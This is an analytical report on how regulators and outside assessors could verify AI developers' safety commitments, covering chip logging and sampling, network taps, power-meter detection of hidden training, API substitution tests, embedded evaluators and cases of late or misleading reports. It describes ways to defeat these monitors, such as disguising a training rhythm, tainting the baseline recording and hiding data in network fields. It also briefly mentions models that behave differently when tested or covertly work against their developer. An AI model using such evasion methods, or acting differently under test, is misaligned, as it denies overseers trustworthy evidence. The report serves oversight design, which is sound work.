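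These penalties could not deter Volkswagen, because nobody expected them when the cheating began. In 1998, makers of heavy truck engines paid about $83 million in civil penalties for using similar software. The largest civil penalty under the US Clean Air Act before the scandal was $100 million, which Hyundai and Kia agreed to pay in 2014. Firms seem to judge their risk from such precedents. Shimshack and Ward studied water pollution from American plants between 1990 and 2004 and argue that plants revise their view of the regulator when it punishes them or others in the same state. Average pollution fell in periods of strict enforcement.

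### Why a predictable test failed

The main weakness in the EPA's testing was that a car's software could detect the test and make the car pass every time. Each year the EPA tested only a few dozen cars that had already gone on sale, but testing more in the same way would not have exposed the cheating. All the cars of one model ran the same software, so testing one on an ordinary road would have been enough.

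American regulators also had a warning from the 1998 truck case. They began to require road tests for heavy trucks afterward, but continued to approve cars based on laboratory tests.

In September 2015, a week after making the Volkswagen emissions scandal public, the EPA told manufacturers that it might run additional tests on any car without revealing them beforehand. Through this testing, it found software that affected emissions in about 104,000 Fiat Chrysler diesel vehicles, and early in 2017 it accused the company of failing to disclose the software. The European Union added a road test with portable instruments for new models in 2017. This test was harder to cheat than the laboratory test, but at first it let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

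### How far the results apply to AI developers

The finding about auditors probably applies best to AI companies, because it depends on how auditors earn their living rather than on the size of the firm they audit. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from credit rating agencies, whose clients include very large companies. At one agency, an internal monitoring team judged complex debt more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. Another study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. AI companies also choose which outside assessors to let in.

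Gujarat's random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy for AI. Dozens of audit firms wanted the work in Gujarat, but few organisations can test the most advanced AI models. If only three can, a developer has a good chance of being assigned the one it would have chosen. Auditors may also need months to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex settings. Paying auditors centrally looks easier to copy, since a levy on all developers could fund audits without letting any developer set its own auditor's fee.

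The effect on pollution may not carry over to AI developers. The Gujarat factories had less than about $2 million of capital each, and the regulator could stop their work by cutting off their electricity. A fine that would ruin one of them would be trivial for a leading AI developer. The power to delay a model's release would be closer to the power to cut off a factory's electricity.

A factory pollutes every day, so an inspector can still catch it next month, and an audited taxpayer will file again next year. A developer, by contrast, decides only once whether to release a particular model, and a later audit cannot undo the release. But developers release new models often and make similar promises each time, so a company caught once would still have future releases at stake.

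Volkswagen is the most like an AI developer of these cases, because it was one of the world's largest companies and a single software decision affected every car. But anyone could hire one of those cars and measure its exhaust, while outsiders have no such access to an AI company's internal models or test records.

There are too few leading developers for a trial like the ones in Gujarat, but a regulator could still use back-checks within each company. If a developer reported 40 safety tests, an outside laboratory could repeat eight of them, chosen at random, on the same version of the model. If the developer had falsified ten results, the laboratory would have a 92% chance of repeating at least one of those tests. The developer would have to keep the exact model and test settings, and the back-checks would not cover tests it had left out of its report.

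## What technical studies say can be observed about AI development

Repeating a developer's tests shows whether it reported those results truthfully, but not what else its computers were doing. Baker and colleagues divide this wider problem into four goals, one for each way of cheating listed earlier: checking that the developer described its declared work accurately, that this work followed the rules, that the developer did no large-scale undeclared work, and that it had no undeclared chips.

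The six layers of verification are different ways to collect the evidence. Each layer could in principle cover all four goals, so a regime that used several would have backups. Strong evidence on three goals is of little use without some on the fourth, because a cheat will choose the route that is least well checked.

| Layer | What it observes | Main gap | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The model, data and code that a chip runs | The chip's owner may break the feature | On sale in basic form, but probably not secure against a government |
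| Network taps | Data passing between chips, or in and out of a data centre | Encrypted data, and results that leave by another route | Designs |
| Power meters and other sensors | How hard chips work, and in what rhythm | The content of the work | Tests on single chips, simulations of data centres |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whatever staff know and choose to report | Violations by a small, loyal group | Ready to start |
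| Staff interviews | Slips and contradictions | Staff who lie well | Ready to start |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and private messages | Well-kept secrets | In use, with unknown success |

The scheme covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Modifying an existing model could take far fewer chips, and the technical layers would probably not detect it.

### Records that chips keep

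A chip can log its own work. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software, and that software could record which model, data and code the chip used. The chip would then sign the record with a secret key, producing a certificate that outsiders could check. This gives the most direct view of any layer, because nobody has to infer the chip's activity from outside.

A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's data. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, already sells a version of it. The UK's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software.

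These features are vulnerable because a cheating company has the chips in its own building and can attack them for as long as it likes. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own versions and those of its rival AMD. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) concludes that existing features, including Nvidia's, are not enough against an adversary with large resources.

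### Chip sampling

Inspectors could check a sample of chips instead of all of them if the chips kept reliable records. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calculated how large that sample would need to be. Each chip's built-in software would copy part of the model in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days, and store a digital fingerprint of the copy. Inspectors would pick chips at random, look for signs of tampering and collect the fingerprints. The developer would have to match every fingerprint to a training run it had declared, so a single chip could expose a hidden run.

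Copies made before a run passes the legal limit prove nothing, since the developer could have stopped there. The calculation therefore covers only the work done beyond the limit. Let k be the share of the developer's chips that do this work, f the average number of copies a chip makes each day, and t the number of days between rounds of inspection. The chance that one randomly chosen chip exposes the run is

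q = k(1 − e^(−ft)),

and n inspections expose it with a probability of 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the limit is 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, and the developer secretly continues a run to twice that limit. The extra work would occupy 4,030 chips for a year, or about 4% of the total (k). With a copy saved every ten days and inspections every 30 days, 95% of those chips will hold an incriminating copy, or about 3.8% of all the developer's chips (q). Inspectors who check five chips a month, or 60 in the year, have a 90% chance of catching the run. After three months, their chance is only about 44%.

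The length of the run makes little difference to the chance of detection. To finish the extra work in three months, the developer would need about 16,100 chips, and each inspection would have a 15% chance of finding one. Five inspections a month would still detect the run about 92% of the time. The size of the run matters far more, as Shavit's figures for a 90% chance of detection show.

| Operations beyond the limit | H100 chips needed for one year | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips | Inspections a year among 10 million chips |
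|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ | 10 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 412,000 | – | 58 |

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch 10 million faster chips worldwide for runs of around 10²⁵ operations. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

Later work has weakened several of Shavit's assumptions. Shavit expected physical inspection to reveal tampering, but Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current chips are robust and give more weight to separate monitoring devices. Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer could spread one training run over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Inspectors would have to treat all the sites as one pool and carry out more inspections. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the extra work in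 the example needed only a tenth as many operations, inspectors would have to check about 600 chips a year instead of 60.

### Network taps

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data, and a tap on the cables between them could record it. Baker and colleagues found that tapping every link would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware that connects the chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping only the cables between a data centre and the outside world.

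The proposed device would compute a fingerprint of all data entering or leaving and pass only the fingerprints to the inspector. The inspector would later choose some at random, and the developer would have to send the original data to a secure facility, which would compare it with the declared work. The device would also rewrite spare fields in the network traffic and even out its timing, because a cheat could hide messages in either. Optical splitters would let the developer see everything the inspector receives, so the two sides would not need a processor they both trust.

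If a developer misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the amount of traffic, but 0.1% of more traffic is more misreported data.

The device aims only to stop the results of forbidden work from leaving the building, so a developer could still do that work inside. Guards or cameras would be needed to stop people from carrying out storage drives, and undeclared data centres would have no tap. Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification, and they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

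Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler use of the same cables. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones between groups. Answers to users' questions would fit through the slow connections, but the huge updates that chips exchange during a large training run would not. This would need only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to read any code.

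### Compute accounting

Inspectors can also use compute accounting, which resembles the accounting for nuclear material. They add up the declared work and compare the total with what the chips could have done. A developer with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days available in a 30-day month. If it declares jobs that used 285,000, the remaining 15,000 would be enough to run 500 chips in secret all month.

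A cheating developer might hide such a gap by inventing jobs or exaggerating how long real ones took. Inspectors could catch this by re-running random pieces of the declared work on trusted computers and comparing the results. If a developer faked ten of 1,000 pieces, inspectors who re-ran 100 of them would have a 65% chance of picking at least one fake.

Partial re-running also has limits. Developers will not hand over their models, so both sides would need a data centre they trust to keep the material secret. Running the same job twice does not always give exactly the same result, so inspectors have to allow for small differences. Baker and colleagues add that a developer might be able to fake convincing records of work it never did, so inspectors would need further tests.

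A developer's use of computation can be simpler to measure when it rents its chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how cloud companies could calculate each customer's total computation from the number of chips, their top speed, how fully the customer used them and for how long. Cloud companies already keep billing and usage records. A customer could evade a limit by splitting its work among several cloud companies, so the companies would have to share information.

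### Can a power meter measure hidden work?

When a company owns its chips, no cloud provider keeps records of how it uses them, but every computation uses electricity. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how well a power meter could limit hidden computation on Nvidia's A100, an older chip.

However, operations vary in how much energy they use. Multiplying zeros in a low-precision number format took 0.8 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, while multiplying awkward numbers in a high-precision format took 19.5. Even if inspectors confirm the number format, the declared work could use anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. A cheat would do the declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy saved for hidden work.

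Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. Measured as a share of the same capacity, the hidden work cannot exceed

(1.09h + 0.13) / 0.51.

Here 1.09 is the uncertainty in the energy used by each declared operation, 0.13 allows for uncertainty in the chip's idle power, and 0.51 is the energy used by the least energy-intensive hidden operation. The hidden work must also fit in the remaining time, which limits it to 2(1 − h) because the lowest-energy format runs twice as fast as the declared one. Both limits equal 1.16 when h is 42%, so hidden work could exceed the chip's entire declared capacity without the meter detecting it. This is a worst case, but in a trial of real cheating schedules, one schedule passed the energy test while hiding 41% of capacity.

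More information helps a great deal:

| What inspectors know or assume | Hidden work the meter cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| Power use and the declared number format | 116% of capacity |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 34% |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much energy as a typical piece of an AI model | 7.1% |
| Also that the chip was warm and loaded throughout | 5.9% |

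Inspectors cannot yet reliably observe a chip's clock speed. Without that measurement, re-running the work barely lowers the limit, which stays near 100%.

Even 5.9% of a large data centre's output is a lot of computing. If the result for one chip held for 100,000 chips, the hidden work could equal the output of 5,900 chips, more than the 4,030 in the sampling example. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, it could equal the output of only 590. Accounts at large reprocessing plants have the same problem.

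### Recognising training from its rhythm

Power readings are better at showing what kind of work chips do than how much they do. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all compute at full power and then pause to exchange results about once a second, a regular pattern that is absent when chips answer users' questions.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations of a data centre whose owner was not hiding anything, it recognised training in at least 96% of five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1%. The meter has to take only two readings a second.

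They then tried eight ways to disguise the rhythm. The only one that often worked was sharply varying how much the chips compute between pauses. The strongest form of this method hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings. Repeated recordings help less than independent checks would, because a run keeps much the same rhythm all day. After a day, the program had detected 87% of the runs disguised this way, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. Most of the remaining runs would have escaped detection however long the recording continued.

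In small-scale training, a developer hiding its work also needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. That might deter a company that is short of chips, but one with plenty could still do it. The method can give false alarms for other work with a regular cycle, and nobody has yet tried it on readings from a real data centre.

Sensors clamped to a single chip's power cable record much finer detail. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used them to record 17 AI models and 25 kinds of other work on one chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used the chips' own activity counters and covered 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised. Both methods identified training with about 97–98% accuracy overall. For the hardest disguises that were new to the detection programs, detection fell to 48% with the cable sensor and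 43% with the counters. A second test brought the cable sensor's figure back to at least 98%.

Inspectors cannot collect examples of every way a developer might disguise prohibited work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore trained a program only on the current a GPU draws during permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. On one chip, the program detected all 188 hidden bursts of training, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

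The result is impressive, but it comes from one chip running a small model, and the cheat did not adapt to the program. If each of 100,000 chips gave one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would need an automatic second check before anyone asked the developer for an explanation.

The method also depends on an honest initial recording of permitted work. Kimpson found that mixing 18 five-second pieces of training into the 340 pieces of permitted work used to set the alarm level made one kind of hidden training undetectable. The program gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to watch closely while making the first recording.

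### Questions to the public model

Several research groups have queried public models to test whether a company serves the model it names or saves money by substituting a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares a service's answers with those from a trusted copy of the promised model. Its queries resemble ordinary use, so the company cannot easily detect them and send them to the promised model.

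Honest companies run the same model with different settings and equipment, which can make it look as if they have switched to a different model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adjusts for these differences, then counts the answers that remain very unlikely for the promised model. The test kept false alarms within its target on all 26 honest services tried. When a company sent 10% of requests to a different model, the test detected it with a few hundred requests, which cost cents.

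These tests work best when the service also gives the probability the model assigned to each word. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) finds that tests based on the text alone catch only some kinds of substitution. The tests also require a copy of the promised model. Anyone can download an open model, but for a secret one the developer would have to leave a copy with a regulator or a trusted laboratory.

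A model that matches the audited model on every question asked may still violate the developer's commitments on other questions. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a company that passes an audit with one model and then releases another that agrees with it only on the audited questions. It cites a proof that, for sufficiently flexible models, no strategy based on questions alone can do better than choosing them at random. Random questions often miss rare faults. If a model misbehaves on one question in 1,000, then 3,000 random questions have a 95% chance of revealing it. If it misbehaves on one in a million, the auditor needs about three million for the same chance. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested.

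*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) argues that auditors need some outside knowledge of what honest answers would look like if they are to notice manipulated ones. Auditors can also look inside the model, but *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) finds that this deeper access improved audit results only slightly. It helped most against deception, because a company would find it harder to fake a model's many layers of internal activity than to change its final answer.

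### Staff, whistleblowers and intelligence

Sensors and questions cannot show whether managers ignored a worrying test result or hid an incident, but employees may know. Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff read some of their employer's declarations in confidence, so that they can recognise a false one. Inspectors would also meet employees regularly in person. If everyone has these meetings, attending one does not identify anyone as an informant. Rewards and anonymous reporting could encourage people to speak.

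Whistleblowing is more likely when more people know about a violation. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 named 287 contributors outside Microsoft, and Google's on Gemini named 1,254. If 287 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94%, compared with 10% if only ten people knew. Real employees influence each other, so these figures are only a guide, but they show why a violator would keep the number of people who know small. That will become easier as AI takes over more of the research.

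Interviews may catch people who would not volunteer information, because a group that lies has to keep its story consistent. The two sides could protect trade secrets by agreeing in advance on a narrow set of questions. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that an unapproved training run would be extremely hard to hide from inspectors who worked beside staff and could question them. Nobody has tested this prediction on an AI company.

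Intelligence agencies can work without the developer's cooperation, so they may find things the developer hasn't declared. Satellites can photograph construction and detect a data centre's heat, but they would struggle to find a data centre underground or underwater. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could count them as they leave the factory and later check that a random sample is still where it should be.

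Chips already sold are harder to track. Nvidia sold nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, by one estimate. If governments lost track of 1% of 10 million chips, the missing 100,000 could do all the hidden work in the sampling example in about 15 days.

### The case for proof

All these channels can produce errors, and some of the errors grow with the size of the developer. Those who want to aim for proof point out that a computer can check a digital record exactly, whereas any measurement of a tank of plutonium solution has some error. A certificate could tie a released model of any size to the data, code and safety tests behind it, leaving no measurement error for the developer and the inspector to argue about.

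A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else, could also solve the problem of secrecy. A developer could use one to show that the model it sells is the model that passed a test. Secure hardware could run the test itself without letting the developer prepare for the questions or the inspector copy the model. The model and the questions would both go in encrypted, and only "pass" or "fail" would come out.

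Harack and colleagues outline a verification system with special-purpose devices in each data centre and a separate data centre that both sides have verified. With such a system, governments could check every large training run without accusing anyone, and spies would gain almost nothing from the inspections. If Coe and Vaynman are right that secrecy blocks most arms control agreements, this would matter more than any improvement in detection rates.

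### What proof cannot do yet

The cryptographic methods are still too slow or too narrow. Shavit judged in 2023 that they could not handle the training of leading models. In 2026 Kimpson and colleagues pointed out that proofs of training depend on the operator's cooperation, and that a hollow imitation of a model that takes little compute to run can pass some zero-knowledge proofs meant to confirm that the real model ran. They also noted that other proofs show that a developer did at least the work it declared, but can't rule out that it did more.

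Secure hardware is faster, but both sides have to trust its design and manufacture. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to check chips for hidden sabotage, which found that no single technique was good enough against a highly capable adversary. Owners usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate monitoring devices would avoid much of that expense, but someone would still have to design, test and install them.

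Even a perfect certificate would cover only the chips that produce certificates. To show that a developer has no other chips, inspectors would still need sales records, satellite images and people willing to talk.

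## How AI developers' commitments have been checked so far

Few of the monitoring methods described above are used at AI companies yet. As of late 2026, outsiders rely mainly on documents that developers publish, incident reports required by law, and assessors that companies have chosen to let in.

### What binds developers in late 2026

| | Main duties | Who may look | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
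| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Work with independent outside auditors or evaluators | Evaluators who reach an agreement with the company | None in law |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical incidents | State officials receive reports but cannot inspect | $1 million per violation |
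| EU AI Act, enforceable against these developers since August 2026 | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | The European Commission, which can demand documents and test models itself | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the Accord as a pledge that companies signed. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a false public promise as a deceptive business practice, even though breaking a pledge does not violate a statute. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek fines if the company breaks it.

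California's SB 53 applies most strictly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

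SB 53 therefore makes a company's own promises legally binding. OpenAI, for example, has declared that its framework under the law is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. But each company decides what its framework promises, so it can make compliance easier by keeping those promises vague.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains this design. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could soon be wrong, so California lets companies choose their own precautions and collects evidence for later laws. Officials still have to decide which companies the law covers, how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports need urgent attention. The report recommends that California strengthen the organisations that can evaluate models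 and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. Experts without ties to the industry are scarce. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

Reporting may fall short because of how the law defines a critical incident. The definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and cases where a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An AI agent that hacked another company without hurting anyone might not qualify. The public also has no official count of incidents, because the emergency office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027.

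European officials have stronger powers. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models have had extra duties since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can appoint independent experts to test a model, demand access to source code, and fine developers for refusing access. It can also restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it entirely.

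European fines can be much larger than California's. Suppose a developer with $26 billion in annual revenue skips a promised test, releases its model early and earns an extra $5 million that it keeps even if caught. A single $1 million fine in California could not deter this, even if detection were certain. The maximum European fine would be $780 million, so a 1% chance of paying it would be enough to outweigh the gain. A regulator may impose much less than the maximum, though, and a developer also risks its reputation and its customers.

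### Assessors inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Under the pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how models behave during and after training. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

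The following month Anthropic said it had started giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can make METR redact certain sensitive findings. But it cannot veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also works with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

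METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on a study at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

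METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

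Outsiders can read this conclusion but cannot check most of the evidence for it, so they must trust METR's reading. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is plausible, but a company hiding bad news could give the same reason. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say where they depended on evidence it had to leave out.

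People disagree about how far to trust METR. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff for the job, that they have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. METR has acknowledged some of the pressure on it. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot in which companies could withdraw silently. METR contested few redactions, partly to protect its relationships with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

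METR has nevertheless published conclusions unfavourable to Anthropic. In May 2026 it found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards. This is good evidence that METR can criticise Anthropic's arguments without losing access, though a finding that required Anthropic to delay a profitable model would be a harder test.

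### Assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September 2026. In November the company announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks across the company | Continuing | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
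| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Four months, six people | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | First of two planned assessments | Its own report, with possible redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December | Its own report, with possible redactions and nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
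| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Continuing collaboration | Some findings, though the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

These terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objecting that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

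Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a safety monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo might establish this from the monitor's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a staff member's account, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

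The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters more. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise inside a company, long before a model's release. If Transluce found such a risk in an internal model, it would tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full findings, but the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report.

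Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But if OpenAI released the model during the delay, customers would start using it without knowing about the problem.

The 2026 terms are still better than the old ones in some respects. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes earlier contracts, which required assessors to get written approval before publishing and treated everything learned from unreleased models as confidential. Under the new terms, Apollo and Transluce write their own reports and can say how redactions affected them. OpenAI used to offer payment to all its assessors, but Transluce is taking none.

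No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep its assessors, so either company could let an arrangement lapse, with some harm to its reputation. A bank cannot remove its supervisors, because legislation gives them the right to be there. Transluce's pilot ends after six weeks. OpenAI intends to allow a fuller assessment in early 2027, but it and Transluce have not settled the details.

The assessors also need clear promises to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that companies seldom make safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

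### Scoring companies against their promises

Researchers outside a company can compare its promises with what it has published. In the most direct attempt, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked 16 companies against eight voluntary commitments made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as outside testing, public reporting and protecting models from theft. They divided the commitments into specific actions and looked for public evidence that each company had carried them out.

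OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

The security scores mostly measure disclosure, so a zero does not show that a company left its weights unprotected. Many companies that kept this promise would also have published little, because they have good reason to keep security measures secret. Suppose 90% of companies that broke the promise published no evidence, and so did 70% of those that kept it. If a company was equally likely to have kept or broken the promise, its silence would raise the chance that it had broken it only from 50% to 56%.

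A lack of public evidence is a much stronger sign of a broken promise when the company promised to publish something. If it promised a safety report by a certain date and published nothing, it broke that promise. A fair scoring system would separate promises to publish from promises about private conduct, because only promises to publish can be settled by looking for a document.

Vague disclosures create a similar problem. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on how much they disclose, gave OpenAI a zero on disclosing how it acquired its training data, although OpenAI had published a statement that the data came from public sources, partners, users and human trainers. A more lenient scorer might have given partial credit for this statement, so two careful studies could agree on the facts and still reach different totals.

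Researchers can also ask companies directly. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI said that several outside organisations had tested both early versions of its o3 model and the version due for release. Such answers fill gaps in the public record, but they are only the companies' own declarations.

### Late and missing safety reports

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. The promises carried no penalty for companies that broke them. Elon Musk's company xAI published only a draft in time and said it would complete the framework within three months. The public record shows that it missed that deadline in May 2025, as the watchdog group The Midas Project pointed out, and published the framework in August.

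In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models and their safety tests. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but didn't publish a safety report, which was short, until about three weeks later. When journalists and researchers noticed the delay, Google replied that the first release was experimental. That August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which the company denied. Anyone can confirm that the report came after the release, but whether Google broke a promise depends on whether its commitments covered experimental releases.

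OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier and did not need one. Nobody disputes that the report was missing, but there is disagreement about which models OpenAI's promise covered. California's SB 53 has since removed some of developers' freedom to decide which models need a report. It requires one no later than the release of any new model above the law's computing threshold.

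### Test results from a different model

In April 2025 Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had come second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which it mentioned in a note to the announcement. Researchers noticed that this version behaved differently from the model they could download. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

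Meta admitted using a custom version but denied training its models on test questions. LMArena said Meta had not followed the site's policy as intended, and changed its rules. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team had "fudged" the results a little.

In a milder case, OpenAI said in December 2024 that o3 had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. The released version solved about 10% when the research group Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had used more computing power for its test, and its staff said the company had tuned the released version for speed and everyday use. The set of problems had also changed. The first score may have been accurate, but customers could not get the performance OpenAI had advertised.

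Both cases came to light because outsiders could test the released model for themselves.

### Disputed safeguards and thresholds

In February 2026 The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had decided to treat the model as highly capable at cyberattacks. For models at that level, its published framework appeared to require safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and OpenAI's safety report indicated that it had not applied them. OpenAI replied that it had complied, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods.

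The alleged breach has not been proven. The framework's wording was also unclear enough that an inspector with full access to OpenAI could have established which safeguards were in place and still not known whether the framework required them.

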